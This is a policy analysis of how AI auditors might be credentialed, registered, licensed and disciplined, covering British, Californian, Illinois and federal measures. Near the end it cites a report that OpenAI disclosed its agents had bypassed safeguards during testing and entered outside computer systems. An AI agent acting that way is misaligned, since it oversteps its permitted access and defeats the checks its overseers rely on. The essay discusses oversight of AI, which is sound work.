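BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* describes a professional register as a likely way for auditors to show that they follow the code. O'Sullivan reported that BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, told a conference in September 2026 that AI assurance was "still an emerging field" with unsettled terms and career routes, but that organisations were desperate for it. BCS had called for registration before the government gave it this job, and a professional body gains from a new profession. Its plan is modest, though, because anyone in Britain could still sell AI audits without joining the register.

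Competence alone does not guarantee an auditor access to the models it needs to test. Britain's best-known AI testers work at the AI Security Institute, a government body that has recruited highly skilled staff and found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing advanced models before release. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on the companies' goodwill.

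### Who claims the work

Accountants argue that they already know how to audit, and can learn or hire the rest. *A new frontier*, in the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) magazine Journal of Accountancy, cites their licence, independence rules and published standards for gathering evidence and reaching a conclusion. They could also model AI audits on System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports, in which accountants assess a service company's controls, for example over the security of customers' data. *AI Assessments* (2025), by the London-based global accountancy body ACCA and the accounting firm EY, makes a related case and distinguishes between assessments of a company's governance, its conformity with a law or standard, and its AI system's performance.

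The accountants' claim is strongest for governance and conformity, where the auditor inspects controls and records. On performance, they rely on other people's expertise. An EY executive told the Journal of Accountancy that an auditor and an IT specialist should work side by side. Groves and colleagues' interviewees also thought teams do the job best, but the accountant's exam covers only part of such a team's work.

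Accountants also lack agreed criteria. Danielle Supkis Cheek, an accountant at the software company Caseware, said that the vendor first considers its own risks, which helps determine the criteria. She calls this process "scope negotiation". A company can't negotiate over which accounting standards apply in an audit of its accounts. California's law nevertheless has an exemption for accountants.

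ForHumanity instead wrote its own criteria, which gives it something definite to examine auditors on. The auditing firm BABL AI also trains and certifies auditors, and the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors offers training and a code of conduct. These bodies specialise in AI, which most accountants don't. But each can decide what an auditor should know, and a buyer has no easy way to compare the results. Many of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed thought their own organisation was the best one to issue certificates.

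Experienced auditors may not bother with these certificates. One interviewee said that many people already doing the work had plenty of expertise and did not need another qualification. If the best auditors don't get certified, a certificate could come to suggest inexperience. A compulsory licence would prevent this by making everyone take the exam, but it would also exclude good auditors who refused.

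Researchers who study audits of the most capable models have focused on the audit rather than the auditor's qualifications. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. Brundage is a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The lowest level is an audit of a particular system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

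Under this scheme of levels, a reader can see how much confidence an audit deserves. Even a brilliant evaluator who gets two weeks with one model can't rule out that the company is hiding something, and no exam would change that. But the levels don't identify competent auditors. A careless one with full access could still miss a dangerous fault, so the scheme would also need some check on auditors' competence.

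### Are credentials premature?

Business groups in California argue that the state should not give AI auditors official status until the field has agreed on standards. In July 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce told a state senate committee that a proposed registry was "premature". It said that without objective standards for judging auditors, a registry would encourage poor audits and create distrust. This account comes from Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-written summary of the hearing.

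The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, made a similar objection in August 2026 to another bill, SB 813, which would have California designate independent verification organizations. It argued that designation might favour particular methods before auditors knew which ones work. It also complained that the bill set too few minimum qualifications, since applicants would not need minimum experience, a record of similar work, accreditation or independently validated methods.

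These two complaints are consistent if the state should vouch only for auditors it can examine properly. But a new field has few people with long track records and few validated methods, so the two complaints together could justify waiting for many years. In the meantime, the Business Software Alliance would require companies to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their own high-risk AI. That would suit members such as Microsoft and OpenAI, because they would face no compulsory outside audit.

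Supporters of regulation reply that standards grow out of regulated practice. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees, an AI auditor, proposed announcing compulsory annual audits for 2027 to give the field a couple of years to prepare. Others said that New York City's law and the Digital Services Act had already made audits more routine. The history of accounting offers some support, since New York State began licensing certified public accountants in 1896, about four decades before the American profession had a committee issuing accounting standards. This shows that licensing can come before standards, but not that the early exams picked out the better accountants.

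Recent experience with AI is less encouraging. The EU set legal deadlines and commissioned standards to meet them, but the standards came late and lawmakers moved the deadlines. New York City avoided this delay by writing a simple measure of bias in hiring tools into its rules. An auditor can learn to calculate the measure in an afternoon, but it doesn't show whether a tool picks good employees. The people Groves and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether such a law is a useful start or reduces audits to a formality.

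The business groups are right to object to a general licence for AI auditors. An exam that covered hiring tools, medical devices and the most capable models would be either too shallow to mean much or out of date within a few years. Their objection is much weaker against other rules, because a state can ban conflicts of interest, require auditors to disclose their methods and remove those who falsify results without an agreed theory of AI auditing. It could also set narrow exams now where criteria already exist, such as on ISO/IEC 42001 or the calculations that New York City requires.

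The reply about regulated practice also depends on other auditors being able to see the work. Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked auditors for their methods, but few supplied any documentation. If compulsory audits stay confidential, they could go on for years without producing a common standard, because nobody could compare them. But if they are published, an early method might become the norm simply because everyone can copy it.

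An examining body could also test whether its certificate predicts good work. It could plant faults in a system, ask certified and uncertified auditors to find them, and publish both groups' scores. This would be fairly easy with a hiring tool, where the examiner can build in a known bias. It would be much harder with the most capable models, because auditors also need to find dangerous behaviour that the examiners have not thought of.

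## Admission: who may sell AI audits, and who disciplines auditors

The third premise is that a public body should decide who may audit. Even if a certificate reliably identified good auditors, the state would still have to decide whether people without one may sell audits. Controlling who may audit involves two powers, admitting auditors and removing those who do bad work, and a legislature can create either without the other.

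### What NTIA heard in 2023

NTIA asked the public in 2023 how to hold AI companies to account, and its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* records a wide range of answers. The AICPA, the accountants' institute, wanted AI auditors to be subject to professional licensing, ethical standards and outside inspection. ForHumanity wanted auditors to be liable for false assurance. Researchers from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (2023) asked for several overlapping mechanisms.

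The software industry was already arguing for self-assessment with confidential results. The Business Software Alliance's *Comments on the National Information and Telecommunications Administration AI Accountability Policy* pointed out that no professional body governed AI auditors, and that companies could choose the auditor with the most favourable criteria and scope. These are good reasons to distrust an unregulated audit market, but weaker reasons to prefer self-assessment, since there the company also sets the criteria and nobody outside sees the result.

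NTIA worried that strict credentials would reduce the supply of auditors and limit who could take part. It thought openness about methods might be the most important check on quality. In March 2024 it recommended mandatory independent audits for high-risk systems, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). For auditors, an NTIA fact sheet (2024) proposed federal guidelines, which are much weaker than a licence.

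### Regulatory markets

In their 2023 paper *Regulatory Markets*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that the government license private regulators and require each company to hire one. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license only regulators that could achieve them. The regulators would compete for clients, write the detailed rules and check that clients followed them. The government would monitor the regulators' results and could withdraw their licences.

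A regulator that found a cheaper way to test a model would win customers, and it could revise its rules faster than a legislature. But companies might pick the laxest regulator, as car owners pick lenient emissions stations. Farley, who wrote to NTIA, expected the market to favour lax audits if it had any effect.

The licence is supposed to prevent this, because a regulator would lose its licence if its clients missed the target. That works only if the government can measure the outcome. Car accidents are common enough to count, but a model might help someone build a biological weapon only once or never, so a lax regulator could have a clean record for years. Credit rating agencies, which the sellers of mortgage securities chose and paid, looked reliable until many of the securities they had given top ratings failed together in the 2007–2008 financial crisis.

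### The measures of 2026

American lawmakers took up parts of this idea in 2026. Several measures use the term independent verification organization (IVO) for an auditor that a public body has approved as expert in AI risks.

| Measure | Must anyone buy an audit? | Who may audit? | Who can remove an auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | No | Anyone who registers, from 2029 | A state agency |
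| California SB 813 | No | Auditors may apply to become IVOs | A state agency, which can end the designation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | A competent third party with no financial interest | No body named in the audit provisions |
| Federal discussion draft | Large frontier developers, twice a year | Licensed IVOs only | A federal centre |

California's governor signed both of the state's laws on 9 September 2026. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from January 2029 without registering with the Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

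Applicants give their business details and any credentials, describe their services in up to 500 words, and supply a standard operating procedure. The procedure must include the standards they use and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. There is no exam, and the agency must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

AB 1405's rules of conduct are more demanding. An audit team must together have the necessary skills, and the agency may add standards of competence and independence later. The report must list anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in evidence or access. These disclosures would have helped readers of HireVue's audit. However, the auditor is required to give the report only to the company, and no one is required to publish it.

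The agency may investigate an auditor after receiving a complaint, remove it from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. The auditor first gets a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. AB 1405 does not provide for routine inspections like the PCAOB's, so the agency will depend on complaints, as New York City's did. California may get better complaints, though, because AB 1405 protects employees who report their own audit firm, and they may well know whether it skipped a test.

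Accountants must register too, but the law treats them as meeting its independence rules if they follow state accountancy law and the AICPA's code and standards. The same applies to any standards the agency adds later, so the agency could tighten the rules for specialist AI firms without affecting the accountants who compete with them. If the agency decides an accountant has broken the law, it refers the matter to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates.

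### A consultancy bids for an audit

Suppose a consultancy wrote a large frontier developer's safety framework, which California requires such companies to publish and follow. In 2029, the consultancy bids to audit whether the developer complies. One member of its proposed team left the developer eight months earlier.

This is a covered audit, so the consultancy must register, but it still can't take the job. AB 1405 forbids auditors from evaluating anything they "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the company. The ban has no time limit and applies to the registered firm, so the consultancy can't avoid it by sending different staff. It could perhaps audit something else, such as the developer's incident reporting, if its earlier work would not reasonably be expected to impair its independence.

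The team member's earlier job at the developer is a smaller problem. An auditor may not assign someone whose job at the company in the previous 12 months involved material responsibility for the subject of the audit or material participation in it. She must wait another four months if she helped run the developer's safety tests, but she could start at once if she worked in payroll. A rival firm that employed her could leave her off the team.

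That rival could also take its fee from the developer, because AB 1405 does not count reasonable payment as a conflict in itself. Its auditors could start working for the developer the day after the audit ends. An earlier draft imposed a 12-month wait, but the final law only bars them from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job during the audit. If the consultancy were a licensed accounting firm, the accountants' own code would apply instead.

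### Does the registry shut out academics?

An academic who tests a chatbot or a hiring tool from the outside probably doesn't need to register, because she isn't assessing the company's internal controls. A researcher who uses published documents to judge whether a developer follows its safety framework is a harder case. AB 1405 bans any unregistered "person" from conducting a covered audit and does not say that the person must be paid.

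But the registry is for "AI auditors", defined in the law as people who assess AI "on behalf of a third party". A researcher working on her own behalf doesn't fit that definition, and neither does a company's internal audit team. Read literally, the ban would forbid their audits and might also prevent them from registering. The legislature probably didn't intend this, and the agency could settle the matter by regulation.

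Academics commissioned by a union or charity are in a less certain position because they work for a third party. They might have to register if they examine internal controls, which would mean paying a fee and giving the company a report. A more basic problem for most uncontracted academics is that AB 1405 gives them no access to the systems they want to study.

### What SB 813 lost

SB 813 comes closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal, except that companies do not have to hire an IVO. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), by January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. It must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, can assess risks and can manage conflicts of interest. An IVO may charge the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result.

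Earlier drafts of the bill offered companies more. The 2025 version would have given developers certified by an approved private body a defence against some lawsuits over harm. A later version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would have set up a seven-member commission to write two tiers of standards, one for compliance with state law and one for systems that substantially exceeded its requirements. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every industry that uses AI.

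The final law has no commission, tiers or special defence. In a lawsuit, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive. Companies therefore have less reason to hire an IVO, but dropping the defence was probably wise, because a certificate that protected companies from lawsuits would have encouraged them to buy it from whichever IVO granted it most easily.

### The audit mandate moves to Illinois

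California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers of the most expensive models hire an outside auditor every year. One version of its successor, SB 53, would have required annual audits of whether large developers followed their own safety protocols, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill in 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed seven recent bills that had included an audit requirement at some stage. None had become law with the requirement intact by July 2026, so California was about to regulate AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them.

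From January 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require some AI companies to hire a third party every year to check whether they comply with the law's safety provisions, including the duty to follow their own safety frameworks. The requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Illinois is the first state with such a requirement, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

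The Illinois text defines independence narrowly. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The text does not explicitly ban auditors from checking their own work, and it sets no waiting period for former employees. A consultancy that wrote a developer's framework would fail California's test but might be able to audit that framework in Illinois.

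The auditor would have to disclose its team's conflicts of interest in the report. It would also have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which a court might read as forbidding auditors to review their own work. It is also unclear whether a continuing consulting contract counts as a financial interest, because the Act doesn't define that term.

SB 315 gives auditors stronger access rights than AB 1405 does. The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though it may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate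 Frontier AI* (2026). For a company just above the revenue threshold, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege in audits. If companies used privilege to withhold the most revealing documents, a broad right of access would be less useful.

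### Federal proposals

The closest American proposal to a licensed profession is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), set their qualifications and conflict rules, and could suspend or revoke their licences. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year. The IVO would check compliance and also assess whether the developer's safety framework was adequate, which is harder.

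The draft combines the parts that California and Illinois adopted separately. It depends on the centre identifying qualifications worth testing, which Britain concluded it could not yet do for audit firms. Virginia's HB 797 is more cautious, providing for a study of licensing. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that Ohio and Connecticut were developing their own schemes, which could leave developers with conflicting standards. A federal law could reduce that problem, and Illinois would let developers comply by following designated federal rules if those rules required substantially equivalent audits.

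One complaint about the White House accord of September 2026 is that it does not define "independent". This matters because two states that both require independence could disagree about whether the same firm is independent, as in the example of the consultancy.

### What developers want

In 2023, OpenAI told NTIA that it supported licences for developers of the most capable future models, but that voluntary commitments should be enough on matters such as testing before release. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill and its compulsory audits.

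Anthropic's position also changed. In 2024 it expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but wanted to try out designs first. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a qualified third party to test powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He wanted the government to be able to block models that failed.

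The framework that Anthropic published with his essay would let evaluators see unredacted risk reports and publish their disagreements with the company. It also suggests exploring licences for evaluators and paying them from government or pooled funds. The payment proposal goes further than the rules in California and Illinois, which both let developers pay their auditors directly.

Large developers can afford audits more easily than smaller rivals, so their support is partly self-interested. The Illinois threshold limits this advantage by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million. Developers also use outside testers for work other than auditing. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, notes that outside assessors can supply extra expertise or staff during busy periods of testing. If an evaluator also audits the developer, these contracts create the same conflict of interest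 as consulting.

Other technology companies are less keen. TechNet opposed SB 813, and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless the legislature amended it. With two other trade groups, they also argued against AB 1405, saying that AI auditors should be certified professionals who answer for negligence and misconduct. Their argument is close to the case for a licensed profession, although they used it to oppose a registry. MLex (2026) nevertheless expects audit requirements to follow California's two laws. It reports that policymakers are less willing to let companies assess their own safety after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had bypassed safeguards during testing and entered outside computer systems.

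### Who writes the rules

Several people warned NTIA that the audited industry could capture the audit system, and California's laws give some grounds for concern. SB 813 requires the working groups that advise on its criteria to include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety. The abandoned commission would have had one seat for civil society and one for workers. Under the final law, the agency only has to consult such groups "as appropriate".

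Accountants also benefited, starting with their exemption in AB 1405. A July amendment to SB 813 would have given a commission seat to an accountant with experience selling AI assurance. The final version dropped the seat but directs the agency to align its criteria with existing professional audit standards where practicable. The Illinois text uses the phrase "generally accepted auditing standards", which comes from financial auditing and could give accountants an advantage until AI auditors have their own standards.

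None of this proves capture. An agency that ignored engineers and experienced auditors would probably write poor criteria, and in California the agency makes the final decision. But the damage from captured rules depends on how much power the rules have. A small auditor loses some time and money to a biased registration form and may lose some clients to a biased designation, while a biased compulsory licence could put it out of business.
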